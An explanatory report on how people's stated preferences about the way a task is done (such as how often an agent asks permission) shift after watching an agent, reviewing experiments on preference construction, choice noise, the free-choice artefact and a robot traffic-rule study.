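# How people's preferences about the way a task is done change after they watch an agent do it

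## What a procedural preference is and how it can be constructed

A procedural preference is a preference about how a task is done, rather than about its result. It may concern the order of the steps, the method, the style, or who has to give permission for what. People who do a task themselves can adjust the method as they go, but people who delegate it usually have to describe the method before seeing any of the work. People increasingly delegate to agents, which are robots or software systems that carry out a task for a person through a series of actions. They often state one procedural preference beforehand and a different one after watching the agent work.

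Suppose a person shares a folder with several colleagues, and over the years it has filled up with duplicate drafts and files whose names no longer mean anything. The person tells a software agent to tidy the folder and to ask before every change. The agent asks whether it may rename a file, then whether it may move another, and continues until it has asked forty times. During the second dozen requests, the person starts clicking "yes" without reading. At the end, they tell the agent that next time it only needs to ask before deleting something.

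It is hard to tell whether this person changed their mind or never quite meant the original rule. The answer depends partly on what a stated preference is.

### Process and result, words and choices

The instruction specified a result ("tidy the folder") and a process ("ask before every change"), and the person revised only the process. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems influence what people come to want, cites psychological research showing that people often keep a goal while changing the actions they use to reach it. The paper concludes that people have preferences about particular actions as well as about the goals those actions serve. Roboticists make the same distinction. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) starts from the observation that robots in everyday surroundings need to understand both their tasks and how they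 should perform them.

Preferences about process can't always be cleanly separated from preferences about results, though. One person may want the forty questions only to avoid losing a file, and would have no use for them if the agent never lost one. Another may want them because colleagues would resent a machine rearranging their work without anybody's consent, and a perfect result would not remove that objection. Both people give the agent the same instruction, but only the second cares about the process for its own sake. Evidence that the agent is accurate should therefore change the first person's preference much more.

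There is also a difference between a stated preference, which a person gives in words, ratings or rules, and the preference their choices show. The person in the example stated that they wanted to review every change, and then approved a long run of changes unread. The clicking may show that they place little value on reviewing renames. It may also show only that they were tired. (Which of the two deserves authority over the agent's next run is a separate question, and a hard one.)

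In utility theory, the standard formal theory of choice, a person has one set of underlying values. Choosing between two things, rating them and putting a price on them are different ways of reporting those values, so the reports should agree, and experiments can test whether they do.

### Preferences that form while people answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested it with pairs of bets. One pair looked like this:

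| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 0.99 to win 4 dollars | 0.01 to lose 1 dollar | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95 |
| Long shot | 0.33 to win 16 dollars | 0.67 to lose 2 dollars | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = 3.94 |

The two bets, one safe and one a long shot, are worth the same on average to within a cent. The participants, 173 male undergraduates, first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A person who would rather play the safe bet ought to ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. Yet 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and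 144 people never showed it. Random variation in answers would not produce this pattern. People were not indifferent between the bets either. When asked how strongly they preferred the one they had chosen, 65% never marked the preference as "slight".

The oddity persisted in a later experiment, in which fourteen students played similar bets for points on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one participant who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times. His selling price for the safe bet was 400 points each time, but for the long shot he asked 500, then 650, then 550. An experimenter could in principle sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy the safe bet back for 400. The experimenter would then have both bets again, and he would be 150 points poorer. The researchers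 explained this "money pump" to participants who saw no reason to revise their answers. Of the eleven they interviewed, six changed a response after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they felt.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that these reversals happen because people pricing a bet start from an obvious number, the amount to win, and adjust downward, usually not far enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they compare the bets attribute by attribute and give the odds more weight. In a later experiment that supports this explanation, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were dinners and cinema passes, which do not translate directly into a price. Since some reversals remained, the match between money prizes and money prices cannot fully explain them.

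That experiment belongs to a wider body of work reviewed in *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995). The review concluded that people faced with important, complex or unfamiliar options build their preferences on the spot, using whatever strategy the task prompts, rather than reading them off a "master list". It followed *Behavioral Decision Research* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1992), which treats judgment and choice in general as constructive processes. A constructed preference, then, is one that a person forms while answering or choosing.

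Slovic reports a finding that bears closely on rules for agents. Researchers described two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people were asked to choose between them, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. When people simply choose, they tend to pick the option that is better on the most important dimension, which is easy to do and to defend. To fill in the missing figure, they have to trade lives saved against cost.

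The rule "Ask before every change" looks like the product of a plain choice, because one concern is prominent (nothing must get lost) and the person has no figure for how much interruption the rule will cause. If so, it would not be surprising for a rule written in advance to be stricter than the trade-off the same person accepts after answering forty questions. This is an inference from experiments about highways to a task involving folders, and none of these experiments involved delegation.

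### Preferences that experience uncovers

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible reasons to dismiss preference reversals, including that participants might behave oddly when psychologists run the study. They designed experiments to rule out each one, but the reversals persisted. Plott later defended stable preferences in a different way, with the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996).

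On this view people have coherent preferences, but their early choices need not reveal them. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) summarises the argument that unfamiliar tasks expose people to various biases, but that with enough incentive and practice they make considered choices that reflect their underlying preferences. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) examines a reading in which reversals leave the standard theory intact because they count as errors in what people state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related idea, in which incomplete preferences can be resolved in exactly one way because the person already has a complete preference and can discover it by observation, introspection or inference. In the folder example, the person would always have minded forty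 questions but had not found that out yet.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to the method behind Plott's hypothesis. He wrote that Plott keeps the assumption of rationality by treating it as latent whenever behaviour fails to show it, and uses psychology only to explain the failures. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that explains illusions but takes accurate sight for granted. For example, people overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur as a cue to distance. A theory that explained only the errors would miss this mechanism. The same worry applies to a person who gives identical instructions after their tenth run, because we can't tell from their consistency whether they have uncovered a preference or settled into a habit.

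### What experience does

If people's answers grow more consistent as they gain experience, that is weak evidence that they are discovering preferences rather than constructing them. Discovery should make answers more consistent, but construction may well do so too, since people can remember an answer they have built and repeat it. If people are discovering preferences, similar people should also end up with similar preferences whatever experiences they had along the way, whereas the preferences people construct can depend on those experiences.

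*Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) is the most recent result in support of the view that people discover preferences they already have. In the experiment, 308 people chose among lotteries from fifteen menus, each presented five times, without feedback. By the end, 57.5% were choosing as though from a single consistent ranking, nearly twice as many as at the start. Practice and reflection evidently made people's choices more consistent, but the design cannot show whether they were discovering a ranking or constructing one.

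An online experiment published as *Preference discovery* (2025) avoids the problem by setting the right answer in advance. The researchers invented goods, decided how much each was worth to the participant, and gave participants only initial guesses about those values. People learned most of their assigned preferences, though not all, and reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. The experiment shows how people discover preferences that already exist, but it cannot show that they come to a new task with preferences already in place. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) adds a reason to doubt that people will find their true preferences, even under the most favourable assumptions. Trying something new means giving up something familiar, so people may stop sampling too early and settle into choices that don't match their true preferences. They are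 less likely to learn about things they initially rate poorly. A person who dreads unsupervised changes, and so always insists on being asked, may never learn how they would feel about an agent that makes changes without asking.

In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) ran a sharper test using repeated markets. They put 175 people through six rounds of auctions for a safe bet and a long shot, then had them choose directly between the two bets. The gap between what people demand for a thing they own and what they would pay for it shrank with experience. In the final round's auction prices it was no longer distinguishable from zero, much as Plott would expect. Preference reversals persisted. Judged by selling prices, 49 people showed the classic reversal in the first round and 42 in the last, while the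 opposite reversal rose from 10 to 19. Judged by buying prices, the classic count went from 39 to 41. Other experimenters have eliminated reversals, but they used harsh penalties for inconsistency that few people face in daily life.

The best evidence that preferences depend on how they are formed comes from *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (Tufano, 2008), which randomly assigned 200 people to 32 small markets. Everyone tasted a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet soft drink, and then stated over six rounds how much money they would need to drink more of it. After each round they learned the market price, which was the median amount stated in their group and gave them no information about how the drink would taste to them. If people had been discovering preferences they already had, the group averages should have stayed roughly equal, because the groups were random.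 Instead, differences between markets grew from 17% of the variation in the first round to 57% in the last, as the amounts in each group settled around that group's own price.

This is not enough to refute discovery in general, because watching an agent is direct experience of what the preference is about, whereas an auction mostly teaches people about prices. Still, Tufano's participants did taste the drink, and those who accepted the price drank it on the spot, yet this did not keep their answers steady. A fair reading is that experience can correct misjudgements, but that other things people see during the experience can also influence their answers.

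The two accounts also have different implications for anyone who writes instructions. If preferences already exist, a question asked before the run measures them crudely and later runs will improve the measurement, whereas if people construct their preferences, the question helps shape the answer. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, therefore compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and Kanwal and Tran describe eliciting preferences as an intervention in itself.

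### A score for each run

A simple model helps to keep the possibilities apart. Call the full sequence of an agent's actions in one run a trajectory. A feature is any property of the trajectory that a person may care about, such as how long it took or how many questions the agent asked. A weight is how much that feature counts in the person's evaluation. The score of a trajectory T is then the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight:

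score(T) = w₁f₁(T) + w₂f₂(T) + … + wₙfₙ(T)

Roboticists call functions of this kind reward functions and use them to specify what a robot should aim for. Designing them by hand is difficult and human demonstrations are often poor, so Bıyık's dissertation is about learning them from people who watch trajectories and say which they prefer.

In the folder example, suppose the person loses 1 point for each question and 10 points for each misfiled document, and nothing else matters.

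| Rule | When | Questions | Misfiled documents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every change | Person's guess beforehand | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Ask only before deletions | Person's guess beforehand | 1 | 1 | −11 |
| Ask before every change | What the run showed | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| Ask only before deletions | Person's estimate afterwards | 6 | 1 | −16 |

The strict rule scores better than the alternative beforehand (−5 against −11) but worse afterwards (−40 against −16). The weights are the same in all four rows, so the person has reversed their stated rule even though what they care about hasn't changed. They would have kept the rule only if one misfiled document bothered them more than 34 questions would.

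The model is crude because the fortieth question probably annoys a person more than the fourth, and an absolute prohibition ("never delete anything of Maria's") is hard to express in points. It also takes the weights as given, though whether people discover or construct them is disputed. Plott argues that the weights exist from the start and people gradually learn them. Slovic argues that they depend partly on how people are asked. For example, people give more weight to the amount they could win when they price a bet than when they choose between bets.

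Even so, the model shows where watching a run can make a difference. The list below orders evidence from several fields for this report. It is not an established taxonomy, and none of the works above proposes it.

1. Beliefs about what a rule costs. The person imagined five questions and got forty.
2. The set of features considered. The agent moves a spreadsheet, a link in a colleague's document breaks, and the person realises that links matter. Until then broken links had no place in the sum.
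3. Beliefs about oneself. The person expected to read every question with care and to enjoy the control. In fact they clicked through and found it tedious.
4. Beliefs about the agent. Forty sensible proposals in a row suggest that it would misfile very little if left alone, so the rule buys less protection than it seemed to.
5. The weights themselves. The person comes to mind interruptions more than they did that morning, or to care less about tidy file names, possibly because of how the agent presented its work.

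Beliefs about oneself and changes in weights are the hardest pair to separate. A person can only be mistaken about a weight that already exists, so the more weights we assume are constructed, the fewer the person can be mistaken about.

Any of the five can lead a person to request that the agent ask only before deletions, so the request alone is not enough to identify which one produced it. Other observations can help. For instance, a researcher could tell the person before the run that their original rule will mean about forty questions. If they drop the rule immediately, the estimate was enough to change it, and they did not need to watch the agent.

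## Telling a changed preference from a noisy answer

Even that test assumes that people repeat their answers when nothing has happened in between, and often they don't. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had people choose between pairs of lotteries, asking each question three times, far apart and without warning. Ninety per cent gave different answers to the same question. When the researchers asked questions three times in a row and said so in advance, 71% still varied their answers. Answers varied almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. Most of those who varied their answers said afterwards that they had done it on purpose, typically to hedge, and 29% of participants paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin decide.

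People may give a different answer after watching an agent even if their preference hasn't changed. A difference counts as a preference shift only if it is larger than noise alone would produce, so we need to know how large a difference noise produces.

### What to expect from noise

Take the two rules for the shared folder. Suppose that whenever someone asks, a person picks A, "ask before every change", with probability 0.7, and B, "ask only before deletions", with probability 0.3. The chance of A followed by B is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the chance of B followed by A is the same. The person therefore gives two different answers 42% of the time without changing at all. On average, a hundred such people would answer like this:

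| First answer | People | Same answer again | Different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| B | 30 | 9 | 21 |

Seventy people choose A on each occasion, so the overall split hasn't changed. But if a researcher showed everyone an agent between the two questions and then looked only at the thirty who first chose B, 21 of them (70%) would seem to have changed their preference to A, the stricter rule, even though the agent had no effect.

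A probability of 0.7 is plausible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. When they had first called an answer "slightly better", they favoured it again in 17 of 29 cases, or 59%, close to the 58% that the example predicts. Even when they had first called it "much better", they favoured it again only 74% of the time. The sample is small, and switching to "about the same" counted as not repeating a choice, but the researchers had given nobody a reason to change their mind.

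People also give inconsistent answers to grave questions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs over ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, people departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on pairs that divided opinion, and 1% or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people and found average rates of roughly 6% to 20%. A before-and-after comparison would show a change more often than these rates, because a person who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time gives two different answers 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time.

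Ratings have a related problem called regression to the mean. Suppose people rate the rule "ask before every change" on a scale from 1 to 7, the average is 4, and half the variance in ratings is noise. Someone who first said 6 probably likes the rule more than most people do, but probably also erred upward on the day. The error won't repeat itself, so the best guess for their second rating keeps only half the distance from the average:

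expected second rating = 4 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 5

By the same calculation, a person who first said 2 should say 3 the second time. The overall average stays at 4, so regression to the mean can't explain a shift in the whole group's average. It becomes a problem when researchers recruit only the people with the strongest views. If they invite only those who insisted on the strict rule, show them an agent and ask again, the group's answers will be less strict on average, whatever the agent did.

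### The artefact in the free-choice experiments

Psychologists made a version of this mistake for half a century. Starting with Jack Brehm in 1956, they asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item usually rose and the rejected one fell. The standard explanation was cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about turning down something good and relieve the discomfort by adjusting their tastes to fit the choice. A study in which people state a rule, approve or reject an agent's actions, and then state the rule again has a similar design.

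In 2010 Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the ratings of chosen and rejected items would move further apart even if nobody's tastes changed. Their argument requires only that ratings measure preferences imperfectly and that choices partly follow preferences. Suppose a child rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, then chooses the apple over the banana. Egan, Santos and Bloom, who had run an experiment of this kind with stickers, assumed that the child would then have a 50% chance of taking the banana over the cherry, unless choosing had changed the child's tastes.

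But a child who rates three fruits equally may still like one slightly more than another. If the child picks the apple over the banana because they prefer it, three of the six possible orders remain: apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana and cherry–apple–banana. The banana ranks above the cherry in only one of these, so children with stable tastes should choose the banana over the cherry about a third of the time. The four-year-olds in the experiment chose their equivalent of the banana 37% of the time.

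Regression to the mean can make ratings look like evidence of a changed preference. When two items receive the same first rating, the tie is partly luck. People tend to choose the item they had underrated, and the second rating tends to correct the error, so the chosen item rises relative to the rejected one even if the preference hasn't changed. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated participants whose true preferences never changed and still found this pattern. The simulation also reproduced a finer prediction of dissonance theory, that difficult choices drive ratings apart more than easy ones do.

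Chen and Risen also ran a comparison that earlier studies lacked. Participants ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice before the second ranking and half made it after. In the first experiment, with 80 people, the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one among those who chose before the second ranking, and 1.75 places among those who chose after it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the choice could not have caused the change in the second group, because they had not yet made it when they ranked the prints again.

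The older method of analysis drops people who pick their lower-ranked print from the choosing group but keeps everyone in the comparison group. Applied to the same data, it misleadingly gave a significant effect (p = 0.046, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time). In a second experiment, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose, and the gains were 1.94 places in the choosing group and 0.94 in the comparison group (p = 0.06). The artefact accounted for about 80% of the apparent change in the first experiment and about half in the second.

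Some critics disputed the formal argument. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reports that Sagarin and Skowronski showed the artefact matters less as people's choices become more random. Alós-Ferrer and Shi argued in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although they could show that it holds in a particular case. Neither reply explains the 1.75 places that prints gained before anyone had chosen them.

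Some of the effect survives proper controls. Izuma and Murayama pooled four adequately controlled studies and estimated it at 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) analyzed 43 controlled studies with 2,191 participants and estimated it at 0.40, with no evidence that publication bias explained the result. In *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, Lee and Pezzulo (2026) cite another sign that the effect is partly real, which is that ratings made after a choice are more informative about the choice than ratings made before it. If the effect were only noise, it wouldn't matter whether the ratings came before or after.

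In *Does choice change preferences?*, however, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) found no effect of choice on preference in a large preregistered experiment with lotteries. They randomly paired a lottery with a plainly better or plainly worse one, so that anyone who wanted more money would reject or choose it as intended. When the alternative was a third lottery, people picked the lotteries they had chosen no more often than those they had rejected. But the initial choices involved no trade-off, and dissonance theory predicts the effect mainly where there is one. The most I would conclude from the numbers is that choosing probably does change preferences, by between two-fifths and two-thirds of the earlier estimate.

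Researchers who study agents repeat the old mistake whenever they group participants by their actions during the run, for example by comparing those who let the agent proceed with those who stopped it.

### Designs that separate the possibilities

The simplest way to avoid mistaking noise for a changed preference is to include a retest group, whose members answer the same questions twice but watch nothing in between. If 55% of the people who watched an agent change their answers and 42% of the retest group do, only the 13-point difference needs an explanation other than noise. Without such a group, it is hard to tell whether evaluating outputs changed people's criteria, which is called criteria drift, or whether people apply their criteria inconsistently.

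Both groups need to state their preferences on the same schedule, because the consistency of repeated answers varies with their timing. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, gave 155 people the same gambles four times and found that their choices matched 80.7% of the time. Choices matched less often when the repetitions were further apart, and more often with practice. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports a similar drift in choices between snacks within a single session.

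A retest group can't show which part of the experience mattered, since any demonstration takes time and draws attention to the subject. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to different demonstrations. One group might watch an agent ask forty questions while tidying the folder, and another might watch it reach the same result with six. If only the first group drops the strict rule, the number of questions is the likely cause. The assignment has to be random because people who choose to watch the more independent agent probably already preferred more independence, which brings back Chen and Risen's problem.

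Delayed follow-up helps distinguish a lasting change from a passing reaction, if the comparison is delayed too. Izuma and Murayama discuss an experiment that tested whether the effect of choosing on preferences lasts three years. Participants made some choices on the first day and, for comparison, others three years later, after the final ratings. Izuma and Murayama object that the interval may have changed how noisy the choices were, and add that the experimenters reported a significant difference between the two conditions only in the first session.

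In a blind comparison, people might judge two records of the same task without learning which agent, or whose rule, produced each one. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients from left to right and shuffled the list of features so that participants would be less likely to recognise a repeated pair. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar pairs of AI-written answers were, then saw some pairs again in reverse order. The researchers also included pairs of identical answers to check attention, and raters gave these the top score in 46 of 48 judgments.

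In a more extreme version of the choice experiments, participants thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up for two thousandths of a second. The screen had shown only nonsense strings, so existing preferences could not have guided their choice. Their liking for the destination they believed they had picked still rose, though the statistical evidence was marginal.

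None of this separates a new preference from a new belief about the agent. To do that, researchers can ask questions that hold the agent's ability fixed: "Suppose the agent misfiles one document in a thousand. Should it ask before every change?" After watching a run, some people will relax the rule if the question doesn't specify accuracy, but give the same answer as before if it does. They have probably changed their view of the agent, not how much they mind errors or interruptions. Experiments with lotteries already hold the chances fixed by stating the odds. Alós-Ferrer and Granic criticise earlier experiments for giving only the names of options, such as holiday destinations, so that people had to fill in the details themselves. People may not believe the error rate given in a question about the agent, however.

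Repeated choices also reveal little about people's reasons. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people to explain their choices.

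### Answers that please and questions that multiply

A demand effect occurs when people give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Someone who has just watched a polished demonstration and is then asked "Would you now let it work unsupervised?" can guess which answer that is. Random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because people assigned to watch the more impressive run can guess too.

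The risk is probably greatest where people have no firm view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine the human ratings that developers use to train AI models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They draw on survey research showing that people without an opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. One rater in their data scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A person without a firm view may well take a hint from the way the researcher asks.

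Several precautions help distinguish a changed preference from a noisy answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked people which answer they would prefer overall, and its instructions avoided presenting personalised answers as better. Chen and Risen told participants that the second ranking was not a memory test and that they should go by what they liked at that moment. People may otherwise repeat an old answer to look consistent, which would hide a real change. Real consequences, such as taking home the chosen print, give people a reason to choose what they actually prefer.

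Long questionnaires can also produce apparent changes by chance. Suppose researchers ask about twenty household tasks before and after a demonstration, and test each for change at the usual 5% level. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each task would need a p-value of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 or lower. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read AI answers before judging them, uses this correction and reports one association at p = 0.055 as approaching significance. Such a result is best treated as a lead to follow up. The correction also makes small real changes easier to miss, so it is better to name the few items that matter before collecting data.

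### A checklist for before-and-after studies

1. Did a comparison group answer the same questions at the same interval without watching the agent?
2. Did chance decide who watched what?
3. Did the researchers keep everyone in the analysis, whatever people first answered and whatever they chose during the run?
4. Did the group's average move, or did people switch in both directions?
5. Could participants tell which agent was which, or which answer the researchers hoped for?
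6. Did any question hold the agent's ability fixed?
7. How many items did the researchers test, and which had they named in advance?
8. Did they ask both groups again later?

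## Rules people relax once they see what the rules cost

If people write strict rules because they underestimate the drawbacks, they should give up some of the rules when shown those drawbacks. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* with 31 people, most of them from a university engineering faculty, who wrote traffic rules for a robot.

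The robot carried materials around a simulated industrial site with loading docks, storage, an assembly line and areas where many people walk. Participants set rules for it by drawing one-way and two-way roads, areas to avoid, and slow zones on a map. They learned from the instructions that the robot already avoided obstacles and could find its way without rules, and that the rules were "meant to guide the robot's behavior". Participants drew 21 rules on average, though one drew only 10 and another drew 38.

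Participants then compared two routes for the same trip in each of up to 20 rounds, seeing how long each route took and which rules it broke. One was the best route so far, and the other was an alternative. The best route at the start was the one that followed the participant's rules as strictly as possible. If the participant picked the alternative, it replaced the best route so far.

### Putting a price on a rule

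The software assumes that each rule has a hidden weight, measured in seconds, and that people prefer the route with the lowest total cost:

cost of a route = travel time + weights of the rules it breaks

(Routes also earn credit for following the roads a person drew, and a rule counts once for every stretch of floor on which the robot breaks it. The examples here ignore both complications.)

Suppose one route takes 90 seconds and breaks no rules, while another takes 60 seconds and breaks a speed limit. Let w be the weight a person gives the speed limit, measured in seconds. If they pick the faster route, then 60 + w ≤ 90, so the limit is worth at most 30 seconds to them. If they pick the slower route, the limit is worth at least 30 seconds.

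Later choices add to what earlier ones revealed. Suppose the same person now refuses a route that would cut the trip from 110 seconds to 60 but break the speed limit and cross an area they wanted to avoid. The two rules together must be worth at least 50 seconds to them. Since the speed limit is worth at most 30, avoiding the area must be worth at least 20.

Each answer rules out some combinations of weights. The software doesn't need to find the exact weights, because many combinations lead to the same routes. To choose the next comparison, it picks five trips at random, finds an alternative route for each, and shows the alternative that would save the most time. After the last round, many combinations usually still fit a person's answers. Wilde and colleagues chose the combination with the highest total weight, so a rule stayed strict unless the answers implied otherwise.

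### How far people relaxed their rules

Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative route, which meant letting the robot break a rule or make less use of the roads they had drawn. They chose the alternative in 44% of rounds. They rejected the original route at some point on 62% of the trips they saw.

| Measure | Rules as drawn | After the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average time ratio | 1.81 | 1.55 |
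| Spread of time ratios between people (standard deviation) | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Average entropy ratio | 0.881 | 0.914 |

The time ratio compares how long the robot's trips take under a person's rules with how long they take without rules. The rules made trips 81% longer at first and 55% longer afterwards, so trips became about 14% shorter and roughly a third of the delay disappeared. The entropy ratio compares how many options the robot has as it moves under the rules with how many it has on a site without rules. A higher ratio means that the robot is harder to predict.

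The finding that 30 of 31 people accepted at least one alternative is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose everyone wanted to keep all their rules but picked the wrong route in one round out of ten, which is within the range of inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues found when people chose between kidney patients. Over 20 rounds, each person's chance of making at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so we would expect about 27 of the 31 to accept an alternative by mistake. Mistakes at that rate can't explain the 44% acceptance rate, though this rate also depends on which alternatives the software offered, and it looked for the ones that saved the most time.

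People who drew more rules relaxed them on more of their trips (a correlation of 0.51). Wilde and colleagues take this as a sign that people are unaware of what their rules will do. That may be part of the reason, but someone with 38 rules also has more delay to remove than someone with 10, and more rules that a shortcut might break.

They also report that people whose rules caused the most delay at first improved the most, with a correlation of −0.88 between the initial time ratio and the change in it. This adds almost nothing to what the table already shows, because when the spread between people falls from 0.43 to 0.22, the correlation must be at least 0.86 in magnitude.

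The difference between new and returning users is more informative. Ten participants had used the system once before, for example in the pilot study. The delays caused by their initial rules varied less than those of new users, and these participants saved less time through the comparisons. Among them, the link between having many rules and relaxing them disappeared. We would expect this if people learn in their first session how much delay their rules cause and write the next set accordingly. But the group was small and not randomly assigned, so returning users may have differed from new users to begin with.

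Participants also rated how well they had specified the robot's behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10. They did this after drawing the rules, after comparing routes, and after a final exercise in which they steered the robot themselves. The average rating stayed between 7.5 and 7.9. People with more rules tended to give themselves lower ratings after the comparisons, but overall, participants didn't react as though they had discovered a serious mistake.

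### A procedure that can only loosen

Every weight starts at its maximum, high enough that no time saving could justify breaking the rule. The weight falls if a person accepts a shortcut and stays the same if they refuse. Participants cannot make a rule stricter or add a new one, and almost half said they would have liked to change their rules during the comparisons. The direction of the change is therefore not evidence of people's preferences, although its size might be. Wilde and colleagues attribute the rise in the entropy ratio to the high starting weights.

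Mistakes loosen rules too. Imagine someone for whom the speed limit is worth 200 seconds, but who clicks on the 60-second route by accident. The software concludes that the limit is worth at most 30 seconds, and no later answer can raise it again. If the same person had refused a shortcut by accident, the rule would have stayed as strict as before. Random errors in an ordinary average partly cancel out, but here they all push the same way. Four of the 31 participants gave answers that no set of weights could explain, and others may have made mistakes that didn't produce an outright contradiction. (Methods that treat each answer as a matter of probability are more forgiving.)

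Another difficulty is that participants may not have meant their rules to be absolute. The instructions said that a one-way road encourages the robot to travel in one direction, and that an area to avoid is a place where robot traffic is undesired. A participant who drew an area to avoid and later accepted a shortcut through it may have thought all along that the robot should stay out unless the detour was too long.

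Roboticists call a rule of this kind a soft constraint. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) defines it in the standard way, as a condition that a person would like a plan to meet but will give up because of its cost or a conflict with something else. If the warehouse rules were soft from the start, the time ratio of 1.81 results from reading people's maps as strictly as possible, and part of the fall to 1.55 comes from correcting that reading. The steady self-ratings fit this explanation.

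Narcomey and colleagues also assume that preferences don't change over time and that answering questions doesn't affect them. The warehouse software relies on a similar assumption, since it looks for one fixed set of weights behind all of a person's answers. If somebody changed their mind in round twelve, the software would either miss the change or record a contradiction, so we can't tell from the study whether people's weights changed. But many people do accept departures from their rules when they see how much time they would save, which is what we would expect if they had misjudged how much time the rules take.

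Two extra groups would have helped. One could have compared the same routes without seeing the durations. If those people had accepted just as many shortcuts, seeing the durations could not have been the reason. The other could have started with every weight at zero, watched the robot take the fastest routes, and then had the option of adding rules that made trips longer. Given enough rounds, people with settled weights should end up with similar rules from either starting point. The final rules in the actual study did become more alike in the delay they caused, but everybody started with strict rules, and a procedure that removes the longest delays first will make people's time ratios more similar anyway.

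### Seconds in view, harm out of view

Participants could see that the robot's shortcut saved 30 seconds and broke the speed limit in a particular zone, but not how many people walked through that zone or how likely the robot was to hit one of them.

People give extra weight to whatever they see as a number. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on trade-offs. In one, 1,000 people chose between an expensive hotel with a high rating and a cheaper one with a lower rating. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of symbols, and half saw the reverse. When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% chose the expensive hotel, compared with 33.0% when the prices were. In a related experiment on restaurants, people were about equally likely to call cost the more important attribute whether or not they saw it as a number, so the format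 seems to have changed their choices without changing what they said they cared about.

Nobody has tested this on the warehouse screen, so we can only guess at its effect there. Participants had drawn the rules themselves and read where pedestrians would be, so they knew something about the rules' purpose. But the site was simulated, so a bad choice would not have hurt anyone.

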